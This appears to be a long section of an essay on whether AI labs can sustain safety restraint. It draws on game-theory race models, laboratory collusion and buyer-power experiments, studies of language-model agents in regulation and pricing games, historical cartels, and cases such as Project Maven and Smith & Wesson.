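*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds an agreement to Han and colleagues' race model. Two developers can promise each other to act safely and accept a sanction if they break the promise. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), the conduct that is best for the group then becomes common at every combination of speed and risk. Of these race models, this one is the closest to a pact among sellers, but it assumes a sanction that real labs would need somebody to impose.

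Customers play a small part in Han and colleagues' race model. In each round, they may discover that a developer is unsafe and refuse its products, leaving it with no income for that round. The effect depends on how far off the prize is. With the paper's figures and a 40 percent chance of disaster, a race of a million rounds favors safe conduct once customers catch unsafe developers about a quarter of the time. A race of 100 rounds favors unsafe conduct even if customers catch it every time, because the developer loses some income but can still win the prize. If labs think this way, buyers will have less influence over them the closer the labs believe they are to the finish.

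### Users who decide whether to adopt

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, give users a decision of their own. Each encounter involves a user who adopts an AI system or doesn't, a developer who is safe or unsafe, and a regulator who enforces the rules or is lax. If the user adopts, the payoffs are:

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
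|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Safe | Lax | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Unsafe | Enforces | εb_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Unsafe | Lax | εb_U | b_P | b_R |

Here *b* stands for a benefit and *c* for the cost of being safe or of enforcing. An unsafe developer loses *u* when a regulator punishes it, and the regulator loses *v* by doing so. ε is the fraction of the benefit that users still get from unsafe AI, and is negative if unsafe AI does them more harm than good. A user who doesn't adopt gets nothing, while safe developers and enforcing regulators still bear their costs.

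Let *x* be the share of users who adopt and *z* the share of regulators who enforce. A safe developer always pays c_P. An unsafe one pays *u*, but only if the user adopts and the regulator enforces. Safe development therefore spreads when

u · x · z > c_P.

In the paper's main example, *u* is 1.5 and c_P is 0.5, so *xz* must exceed one third. If half the regulators enforce, 80 percent adoption is enough but 60 percent is not.

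The developer's revenue, b_P, doesn't appear in the condition because these users can't tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, so both sell equally well. The developer's only incentive to be safe is the threat of punishment.

In the basic version that fear disappears, because a lax regulator always does better than one who enforces, and developers then become unsafe. Users keep adopting AI if unsafe AI is still of some use to them, and otherwise stop. Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. In some runs this creates an endless cycle in which enforcement makes developers safe, regulators find nobody to catch and stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return.

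In the next version of the model, users can see the regulators' record and refuse AI overseen by a lax regulator. Since regulators are funded only when people adopt, these discerning users give them a reason to enforce the rules. When all developers are safe, a regulator gains by enforcing if b_R · *x* > c_R, where b_R is its funding from adoption, *x* is the share of users who are discerning, and c_R is the cost of enforcement. If b_R is 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, more than one user in eight must be discerning. If enforcement costs 5, even a population made up entirely of discerning users is not enough. Discerning users also fail in the simulations when regulation is expensive. They can even leave themselves worse off by refusing systems that would have been useful despite being unsafe.

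The paper also lists safe development under lax regulators as a stable outcome when unsafe AI is harmful. This looks like an algebra error, because by the paper's equation a developer would save c_P by switching to unsafe development and would face no punishment.

Users need some way to learn which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who might tell them. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users can instead pay to check the developer themselves, and leave if they find its system unsafe. In this model, the developer's revenue does matter. Suppose that a sale is worth 4, safety costs 0.5, the relationship lasts ten rounds and there is no punishment. A safe developer earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 4 a round from users who never check, but averages only 0.4 from those who do, because they leave after the first round.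 The safe developer therefore earns more as long as fewer than about 86 percent of users trust developers without checking.

But checking costs money, and once developers are safe, users who don't check do better than those who do. Others copy them until being unsafe benefits developers again. Bashir and colleagues find three long-run outcomes: unsafe AI that nobody adopts, unsafe AI that most people adopt, and safe AI that most people adopt. The third arises only if the punishment for unsafe AI exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check occasionally.

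### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play Alalawi and colleagues' game, with one agent as the user, one as the developer and one as the regulator. They used GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others, and kept most of the original payoffs, including enforcement costs of 0.5 and 5. In single-round games, letting users judge regulators by their record made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant. The same change led the Mistral agents to stop adopting, develop unsafely and regulate laxly. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first but less as the game went on, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell and then recovered.

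So whether discerning users helped depended on which company's model was playing. Both models are also well behind today's. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts frontier models into the race from *Falling Behind*, including versions with more than two companies, and reports in its title that their policies are extreme and less varied than people's. Such experiments may offer some evidence about how AI agents would behave if a lab or a ministry let them negotiate, but they are poor evidence about how labs and ministries behave.

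### One buyer in place of many users

None of the users in these games is large enough to change the outcome alone. Suppose one buyer in Alalawi and colleagues' model accounts for a share σ of adoption and buys regardless of what the regulators do, while all other users are discerning. A lax regulator then loses only the other users' adoption, so enforcing is worthwhile if b_R(1 − σ) > c_R. If the enforcement cost c_R is 2 and b_R is still 4, a buyer with more than half the market leaves the regulators with no incentive to enforce for any user.

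A buyer with aims of its own could have more influence. If it refuses to deal with safe developers, perhaps because their precautions include limits on use, a safe developer loses σ · b_P. With the paper's payoffs, developers then do better by being unsafe once this buyer has more than a quarter of the market, even if every regulator enforces. A buyer that can recognize safe developers and buys only from them makes safety the better choice with an eighth of the market and no regulators. These shares depend on the payoffs in the example, but they show that a determined buyer may need only a small part of the market when safety costs little compared with revenue.

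A large buyer also has more reason to check what developers do. In Bashir and colleagues' model, one user's checks have no effect on developers' behavior, so each user gains by leaving the checking to others. A buyer with half the market can expect developers to respond to its checks. A state buyer, however, may also control the regulator and could waive the punishment for a developer that gives it what it wants.

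Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that users in their model can't choose among AI systems and that the model doesn't fully capture the race between companies. In the model, a developer that turns down an order loses some revenue, but no rival gets ahead by taking the order.

The models that do contain a race represent customers with only one or two parameters. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed and that letting capability get ahead of safety brings a constant disaster rate of 0.9. If a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2 and its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1, the firms can sustain joint restraint. If customers pay more for capability, so that the first rate is 3, the firms can't sustain it. A buyer that always chooses the most capable AI model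 could therefore end the firms' restraint without asking them to abandon it.

In Gan's model, labs compete for a final commercial prize, and a lab with a year's head start has 2.5 times a rival's odds of winning it. Gan notes that being first counts for less if customers can switch to a later model. If early arrival matters half as much, the risk with three labs falls from 75 to 49 percent, and if it matters twice as much, the risk rises to 81 percent. By this reasoning, a buyer that keeps its contracts short and its systems compatible with several labs' models helps lower the risk, even if it doesn't intend to.

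Demanding more safety work may achieve less than the buyer expects. When Gan requires every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 53.6 percent. They put the other 75 percent into research and leave nothing to serve customers with, which no real lab could do. This happens in the model because the labs' payoffs don't include revenue from customers, so winning or losing a large order makes no difference to them.

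No published model appears to combine an AI race, an agreement among the developers and a dominant buyer. The models in Fudenberg and Koh, in Gan, and in *Voluntary safety commitments* include a race and some form of joint restraint, but no buyer that acts on its own. In the adoption games, users can refuse to adopt but have no rival developer to turn to. Snyder's work on buyer power has a large buyer facing sellers who collude, but no race to be first and no risk of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes states, but as racers rather than buyers, each deciding whether to build superintelligence or pause.

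The gap matters because the separate models lead to conflicting advice. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues, without a formal model, that "a government with only one capable AI vendor would have no leverage" and that competition is a tool of governance. In Gan's scenario, a third lab adds 22 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A government that keeps an extra lab in business for leverage would have to use that leverage to secure large safety improvements just to offset the added risk.

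## Tests of the theory in laboratory markets and past cartels

Experimenters can use laboratory markets to test directly how much an extra seller weakens restraint. The players are usually students, who earn more cash if their firms make more profit. These markets have little in common with the AI industry except some of its incentives, which are what the theory is about.

### Why four sellers are many

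*Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared laboratory markets with two, three, four and five sellers. Each seller chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Some pairs held output down and shared the higher profit. Groups of three produced about as much as theory predicts when each firm maximizes its own profit (the Cournot equilibrium), and groups of four or five did not collude.

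The temptation to cheat doesn't grow fast enough to explain such a sharp change. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. Two sellers who restrain themselves each make 25 units and earn 1,250. A seller that defects makes 37.5 units and earns about 1,406, and in equilibrium each earns about 1,111, so the critical discount factor is 0.53. With four sellers, it rises only to 0.61.

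More time does not seem to be enough for larger groups to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly became collusive, as they had in an earlier experiment, but no market with four sellers became permanently collusive, and average output in those markets stayed above the equilibrium level.

Executives might behave differently from students. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) mentions an experiment by Waichman and colleagues that included managers. When players couldn't talk, pairs colluded more often than groups of three, but the difference was not statistically significant among the managers.

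### What talking adds

A more likely explanation is that four people who can't talk have trouble settling on a joint plan. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared groups of two, four and six sellers with and without written messages. Pairs found it easiest to collude when sellers couldn't exchange messages, but the number of sellers made no significant difference when they could.

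Sellers in that experiment chose their output, whereas those in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) chose prices, and 300 simulated consumers bought from the cheapest seller. With *n* sellers, one who undercuts the rest takes the whole market once and earns nothing afterwards, while one who keeps to the agreement gets 1/*n* of the profit every time. The critical discount factor is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n*, which rises faster with *n* than in the output example.

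| Sellers | Threshold when they choose output | Threshold when they choose price |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

After 20 rounds, the game had a five in six chance of continuing after each round, which works like a discount factor of 0.83. By the standard calculation, groups of two and four could sustain an agreement, groups of six only just could, and groups of eight could not. Yet a minute of typed chat before each round raised profits in groups of every size, including eight. The messages were not binding, so in theory they did not change the incentive to cheat.

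Smaller groups colluded more successfully even with chat. Medium-sized groups gained the most from chat, presumably because pairs can often collude without talking and large groups struggle even when they talk. The two experiments suggest that talking helps sellers agree on a plan but doesn't remove the temptation to break it. If so, the number of sellers matters less when an extra seller adds little to that temptation. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this is only one possible interpretation.

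AI has about four leading labs. This evidence suggests that is too many to sustain restraint without communication, but perhaps not if the labs can talk to each other. Their situation is closer to the game in which firms set prices if a defector has enough chips to serve its rivals' customers.

Fonseca and Normann also review earlier experiments in which a seller could announce its price but the sellers couldn't discuss it. These announcements typically lost their effect over time, whereas discussion among all the sellers kept prices up. An AI lab's public pledge is more like an announcement, though chief executives who answer one another's essays are coming close to a discussion.

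In one version of the experiment, groups of four that could chat at first went on colluding successfully after they lost the ability to chat. So if a government allowed labs to discuss restraint for a limited time, their coordination might continue after the permission ended. Lasting coordination on safety would be welcome, but much less so if the labs had also learned to keep prices up.

### Buyers who hold out

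The consumers in Fonseca and Normann's markets were computer programs that bought whenever the price was low enough. In *Buyer Concentration as a Source of Countervailing Power*, Engle-Warnick and Ruffle (2006) had people play the buyers as well. One seller posted a price in each of 30 rounds, and either two or four buyers decided how many of their four units to buy. Buyers could put pressure on the seller only by turning down profitable purchases. They couldn't talk to each other or see what the others bought.

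The price that would have maximized the seller's profit was 0.20 above the middle of the competitive range. The median price was 0.12 above the middle with four buyers and 0.07 below it with two.

Buyers in pairs held back about as much as buyers in groups of four, with each withholding an average of 0.79 units a round, compared with 0.77. Engle-Warnick and Ruffle therefore ran the markets again with sellers who knew only that they faced a small number of buyers. For about the first 14 rounds, prices were much the same with two buyers as with four. Sellers in the original markets who knew that they had only two buyers seem to have cut their prices out of caution, because losing either would be costly.

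From round 15, however, the gap returned as prices in the two-buyer markets kept falling. Caution about the number of buyers can't explain this, because these sellers still didn't know how many buyers there were. The sellers tended to lower their prices when refusals rose, so the buyers' behavior may have had some effect of its own.

A lab may likewise relax a restriction for a large customer that has threatened nothing, and anyone who later looked for evidence of pressure would find none. But the experiment had only one seller, so it shows how a large buyer gets concessions, not how it breaks up an agreement between sellers. In an earlier experiment of Ruffle's with two sellers, buyers in pairs turned down seven times as many profitable units as buyers in groups of four, and prices were significantly lower with the pairs. When one of only two buyers stays away, both sellers have to compete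 for the other. But each of the paired buyers also had twice as many units to buy, which made it cheaper to forgo some purchases.

### Does size alone earn a discount?

In the experiments on the number of buyers, everyone in a market was the same size. Normann, Ruffle and Snyder (2007), in *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, put one seller in a market with three buyers. Two buyers wanted one unit each and the third wanted two, and each unit was worth 100 to its buyer. The buyers made sealed offers, which the seller could accept or reject. Producing all four units always cost the seller 80, but the cost of each additional unit rose in some markets, stayed constant in others, and fell in others. The 72 participants each played 60 rounds.

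| Seller's cost per extra unit | Average bid per unit, large buyer | Average bid per unit, small buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Rising (0, 5, 15, 60) | 39.5 | 44.8 |
| Constant (20 each) | 34.6 | 34.5 |
| Falling (60, 15, 5, 0) | 40.9 | 40.2 |

These are averages for the last 30 rounds. The large buyer bid less only in markets where costs were rising. Its bids there were about 12 percent lower, or 14 percent lower counting only the bids that the seller accepted. Sellers in those markets turned down 40 percent of the small buyers' bids but only 10 percent of the large buyer's.

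If the seller has already agreed to supply everyone else, a small buyer's unit is the fourth, which costs the seller 60. The large buyer's two units are the third and fourth, which cost 15 and 60, or 37.5 on average. The seller can therefore accept a lower price per unit from the large buyer. When every unit costs the same, a large order has no such advantage. The theory predicted bids of 60 from the small buyers and 37.5 from the large buyer. It was right about the large buyer, but its prediction for the small buyers was far too high.

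If labs' costs follow the same pattern, a large customer gets better terms from a single lab when computing power is scarce and the last requests are expensive to serve. When the lab has chips to spare, size alone doesn't help the customer, which would need another supplier to turn to for better terms. Normann and colleagues cite two studies of real industries that found discounts for large buyers where suppliers competed but not where the supplier was a monopolist.

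Ruffle (2009), in *When Do Large Buyers Pay Less?*, comes closest to testing Snyder's theory that large orders tempt sellers to stop colluding. He varied the number of sellers and the relative sizes of the buyers. The results followed the theory's predictions "to a surprising extent". A small change in either could create or remove the large buyers' discount.

Small buyers sometimes paid extra, which the theory hadn't predicted. The equivalent in the AI market would be a lab that tightened its usage terms for small customers while relaxing them for a ministry. However, none of these experiments included usage terms. Buyers could bargain only over price and quantity.

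### AI agents as sellers

Two 2026 experiments used software in place of firms. In *AI Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium on defense purchasing, Tai (2026) simulated a government that awards each contract to the lowest bidder. The bidders were Q-learning programs, which try different bids and keep a running estimate of how well each pays. They could bid from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth, and supplying the contract cost them nothing. Under full competition, they would have bid one sixth.

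After 100,000 auctions, two programs bid about 0.6 on average, more than three times the competitive bid. With three programs, the average was about one third. Tai repeated each simulation 100 times with similar results. The programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their bids. Tai cites the lower average bid with three programs as a reason for the government to attract more defense suppliers.

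In the run that Tai examines in detail, a program whose bid of two thirds had lost to a bid of one half would respond with a bid of one sixth. This looks like punishment, but Tai calls the evidence only suggestive. The simulated government is also very passive and, unlike Snyder's buyer, never pools several contracts into one large order.

High prices alone don't prove that sellers would punish a rival for cheating, because the prices may have some other cause. Tran and Yu (2026) devised a test for punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copy a market while it is running, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compare what its rival does next in the two versions. The versions are otherwise the same, so any difference is a response to the cut.

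Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices by trial and error against different rivals. Models trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned that cutting the price didn't pay, and two copies of such a model settled at a profit 1.50 times the competitive level. Two copies of a model trained against a rival that often undercut it earned 1.49 times the competitive level, so both pairs would have looked like the same cartel to anyone who saw only prices and profits.

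When Tran and Yu forced one model to cut its price by 10 percent, the rival in the first pair did not respond, so the cut was profitable. Both models had learned to avoid price cuts as if they would be punished, though neither would punish one. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut in full, and the model that cut first lost money. But the second kind of training produced an enforced cartel in only four of nine attempts, and even then, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable.

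A price war would have stopped the undercutting rival and earned the model more, but none of the models learned to fight one on its own because they hardly ever tried it. Among the larger models that Tran and Yu tested without training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses, but prices reached cartel levels in only two of its eight sessions. Other models wrote about price wars but never fought one.

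The problem that Tran and Yu identify applies to people too, although these programs are no guide to how AI companies behave, with their boards, lawyers and investors. If several labs pause for a year, they may be deterring one another, or each may have a private reason to pause or wrongly believe that the others would respond to a breach. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right until one of the labs resumes, and nobody can run a copy of the industry to find out.

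### How long real cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys decades of research on real cartels. The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year, others lasted between five and ten, and some lasted for decades.

Cheating ended some past cartels, but more often the trouble came from new competitors or from market changes that forced members to renegotiate. Price wars frequently grew out of this bargaining, so what looked like punishment for cheating could be a dispute over who should get what. The cartels that survived tended to have an organization that could adjust the agreement when conditions changed.

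Both problems are acute in AI, where new suppliers keep appearing and the technology changes every few months. Verification deals with cheating, the less common cause of failure in this record. It wouldn't help labs that had all kept their word but could no longer agree on the limit, or that faced a new open-weight model from outside the agreement. But cheating may look unimportant partly because groups that couldn't monitor one another seldom formed cartels, or formed ones that ended too soon to leave a record.

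In a later study of international cartels, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels were less likely to collapse if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Causation may run the other way, because members of a failing cartel have more cheating to retaliate against. Even so, the result is awkward for a theory in which the threat of retaliation holds the agreement together, and it favors the temporary, limited punishments of Green and Porter's model over a permanent race.

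Large customers have sometimes enforced cartels. In *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996), Granitz and Klein describe how American railroads in the 1870s agreed on each railroad's share of the oil traffic. Standard Oil, the dominant refiner, shifted its shipments among them to maintain those shares. A railroad that secretly cut its rates could therefore expect to gain little traffic.

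Standard was a friendly buyer like the one in the earlier example, but in return it wanted and got the railroads' help in dominating refining, and its competitors paid for the arrangement. A government or cloud company that held an agreement among labs together might also expect a reward, such as early access to the best models or better terms than its rivals get.

### Carmakers that held back cleaner technology

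In January 1969, the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution. The companies shared their patents free of charge and, according to the complaint, agreed that none would install a device before the others. They had presented the arrangement to the public as cooperation on a shared problem.

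In 1964, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. State law made such controls compulsory once the state had approved at least two devices. That June it approved four, all from outside manufacturers. By August, the carmakers had decided that they could fit their own systems to their 1966 models. Outside suppliers had shown that the controls were feasible, and a state with a large car market could require them.

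The carmakers settled the lawsuit later in 1969 with a court-enforceable consent decree, without admitting wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents free of charge.

In July 2021, the European Commission fined the Volkswagen group and BMW a total of €875 million for a similar agreement. Between 2009 and 2014, the two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. According to the Commission, they had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required but avoided competing to do so. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

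These agreements probably lasted as long as they did because most car buyers would not have paid much for cleaner exhaust, which largely benefited other people. A company that broke the agreement would therefore have gained few customers. In the three-lab example, if a defector earned only 33 instead of 70, the critical discount factor would be 3/23, or 0.13, and even very impatient companies could keep the agreement.

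A carmaker that broke the agreement could also have harmed itself by showing regulators what they could require of every carmaker, including itself. Every member therefore benefited from silence about what was technically possible. AI labs could be in the same position over safety measures that are expensive but feasible.

The carmakers held back something that would have benefited the public, while labs that restrain themselves say they are holding back something dangerous. Unlike the carmakers' customers, buyers of AI want the more capable models that would be held back and will pay for them, so the temptation to defect is much larger. The long duration of the carmakers' agreements is therefore poor evidence that restraint on the pace of AI development would last.

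An agreement among labs on safety standards would resemble the carmakers' agreements more closely, since customers may not notice or value the difference between adequate and excellent safeguards. If every lab promised to do at least a certain amount of safety work, that amount could easily become the most any lab did. Leaving each lab free to advertise that it exceeded the minimum would reduce this danger. A large buyer could reduce it further by paying for the extra safety.

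### The cartels nobody found

Researchers can usually study a cartel only if firms form it and the authorities detect and prosecute it, as Fonseca and Normann point out. Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, estimated that the chance of detection in any one year was at most 13 to 17 percent for a sample of American cartels that were all eventually caught.

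The surveys may miss the best-run cartels, which would make collusion look more fragile than it is, but they may also miss cartels that collapse within weeks, which would make it look sturdier. When the authorities end a cartel, nobody learns how long it would otherwise have lasted.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that firms that can keep prices up without talking have little reason to risk an illegal meeting, so cartels may be rare in the industries where collusion is easiest. If two or three labs each held back because they expected the others to do the same, they might never sign or say anything that an investigator could find.

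Nearly all of this evidence, from laboratories and real industries, is about prices and quantities. Agreements to hold back technology are probably harder to detect than price-fixing, because nobody can easily complain about a product that no company has developed, whereas an overcharged customer has an invoice as evidence. There may have been many more of these agreements than the two carmaker cases suggest.

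## Earlier attempts to restrict sales, with the state as buyer

Refusals to supply a government usually become public, which makes them easier to study than secret agreements among sellers. Google refused a state customer when it left a military drone project in 2018, as did three companies when they stopped offering facial recognition to US police in 2020. The US government supported restraint, however, when Smith & Wesson agreed to sell safer handguns in 2000 and when makers of synthetic DNA began to screen their orders.

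### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyze drone footage for a program called Project Maven. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor. Executives played the work down as a $9 million contract, but the company expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* reports that almost 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract. Fortune (2018) reported that in June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

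The Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about the project in October 2017, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2018). Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* said Google's exit was unlikely to slow the development of autonomous weapons. Microsoft and Amazon had already competed for Maven contracts, and their employees hadn't resisted in the same way.

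That prediction seems to have been right. In March 2019, the month Google's contract ran out, Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019) reported that the defense start-up Anduril had won work on Maven. In December, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) described the data company Palantir as Google's replacement. According to DatacenterDynamics, Microsoft began Maven work worth $30 million in 2019, and Amazon began work worth $20 million in 2020.

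Google had no agreement with these companies, so none of them broke a promise by taking the work. The contract was also riskier for some sellers than for others. Google's employees feared that it would damage the company's brand and its ability to attract talent, while Anduril and Palantir had made defense work part of their business. A buyer with many possible suppliers doesn't need to persuade a reluctant one if it can find another that is willing.

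Google also promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that it was unclear whether the company's new principles would keep it out of similar programs. In February 2025, Google removed the promise from its published principles. The following year, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". Fortune (2026) reports that Google told its staff it "proudly" works with the US military. The article adds that the company could now argue that its rivals had accepted similar terms and that refusing would be risky.

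The weapons pledge lasted more than six years, much longer than the Pentagon needed to replace Google on Maven. The employees who had forced the original decision had less influence by 2026.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over police killings of Black Americans, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced different limits on facial recognition within a few days of one another. Washington Examiner's *Tech giants back off from providing facial recognition to police* reported that IBM told Congress it would stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition software. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition program for one year. Microsoft's president said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use, according to Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*.

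IBM and Microsoft gave up little business by making these promises. IBM's facial recognition business lagged behind its competitors', as Consumer Reports noted, and Microsoft said it had not been selling to police departments, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Amazon was the company most clearly giving up existing customers.

*Tech Giants Face Off With Police* noted at the time that other companies were still serving the police. They included long-established suppliers such as NEC and Idemia, as well as Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of photographs copied from the internet. In 2023, Clearview's chief executive said that US police had run almost a million searches with its software. That is the company's own figure, but it suggests that departments that wanted the technology could get it.

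The police also differ from the Pentagon as buyers. The United States has thousands of separate police departments, so Amazon could refuse them all without offending any one very large customer. Some public authorities also did not want the technology. Crockford, of the American Civil Liberties Union, points out that San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already banned face surveillance and that Boston was about to.

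Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass suitable rules. Congress didn't, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. Amazon replied that its ban on police use of face comparison in criminal investigations still applied, and that Rekognition had many other features. Microsoft tightened its terms in 2024 to stop US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

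IBM's promise was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023, the company took a contract worth about £55 million to supply the British government with a biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its 2020 letter because the system was neither general-purpose software nor meant for mass surveillance.

Amazon still hadn't resumed police sales more than three years after suspending them, even though its rivals were free to take the business. This is evidence against the view that outside suppliers always undermine restraint. Amazon probably had little to gain from resuming. The temptation to defect is *D* − *C* in the cartel formula, and sales of one product to police departments are tiny for a company of Amazon's size. A restriction on a major government cloud contract would be a harder test of restraint.

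### Smith & Wesson breaks ranks

By 2000, American cities were suing gunmakers over the costs of gun violence, and the federal government was threatening to join them. On March 17 of that year, Smith & Wesson, the country's largest gunmaker, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several state and local governments. The federal housing department (HUD 2000) announced that the company would put locks and other child-safety devices on all its guns and introduce "smart gun" technology in new handgun designs. The company also accepted controls on how its dealers sold guns.

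In exchange, the governments dropped the lawsuits they had threatened against the company, as the gun-control group Brady explains in *Smith & Wesson Settlement*. The company was also to receive preference when federal, state and local governments bought guns. The article *Smith & Wesson*, in the shooting magazine Handloader, calls this preference the agreement's "carrot".

The government hoped that other gunmakers would follow. In *Remarks on the Gun Safety Agreement With Smith & Wesson*, President Clinton praised the company for setting an example of responsibility. Gun owners were furious. NRA-ILA (2000), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, accused the company of surrendering and leaving its competitors to "carry on the fight for the Second Amendment". According to Hausman, about 22,000 retailers stocked Smith & Wesson products. The agreement restricted how they could sell,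 and some dropped the brand. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* says that a boycott almost bankrupted the company.

Its rivals therefore had good reasons to stay out. Suppose that five gunmakers have equal shares of the market, that governments buy one handgun in ten, always from companies that have signed, and that customers who boycott a company spread evenly among those that haven't signed. The first company to sign gains as long as it loses less than 44 percent of its private customers. A second company would share the governments' orders with the first and would no longer gain the first one's lost customers, so it gains by signing only if it loses less than 22 percent of its own private customers.

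If all five companies signed, angry customers would have no other new guns to buy, so none of the companies would lose sales to the others. But each would want to see the others sign first, as in the stag hunt. By staying out, Smith & Wesson's rivals also kept the option of winning in court or waiting for the November 2000 election, which Smith & Wesson had given up.

Police forces and the military could obtain exceptions to the agreement's terms by certifying that they needed them, according to *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* (Kopel 2000), a hostile commentary that lists the terms. Governments were using their purchases to obtain limits on civilian sales that they did not fully accept for themselves. This probably made the agreement easier for them to sign, but it gave gun owners another reason to resent it.

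Smith & Wesson soon narrowed its promises. The Violence Policy Center favors gun control, and its *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* argued that the company's interpretation made the settlement a sham. Smith & Wesson said, for instance, that the requirement for buyers to pass a safety exam applied only to its own products, and that the NRA's basic pistol course would probably be enough. The company was also already supplying trigger locks with its handguns before the agreement.

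In May 2001, the company's British owner sold it for $15 million plus debt, having paid $112 million for it in 1987. A later update to NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000) says the new Bush administration abandoned the agreement. Congress removed much of the remaining pressure in 2005 by shielding gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and the companies that had waited never had to make the concessions.

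The hostile buyers in this case were private customers, who together mattered much more to Smith & Wesson than the government did and could see exactly which company to punish. A friendly state has to remain friendly after an election, and it may have to offer more than a preference if its orders are small compared with the private business that restraint puts at risk.

### Makers of synthetic DNA

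Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry began screening without a legal requirement. In 2006, a reporter for The Guardian used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome, which the supplier delivered to a house in London. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium to coordinate their security practices, both to prevent misuse and to influence future regulation. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

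The companies then disagreed about how thorough screening should be. German firms in another association were drafting a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, instead proposed an automated check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. This would have been faster and cheaper but would have missed more of them. Critics objected that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November, they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a shared screening protocol.

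Companies can defect while appearing to cooperate by adopting a cheap standard. GeneArt and DNA2.0 had to announce theirs because a standard is of little use unless others know about it, and the announcement let critics compare it with existing practice. A company that quietly spent less time on each suspicious order would have been much harder to catch.

The economic pressure persisted. *Safety by design* points out that the price of DNA has fallen while the cost of screening has not, which puts firms that screen at a disadvantage unless the law requires everyone to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that the major providers commonly screened their orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

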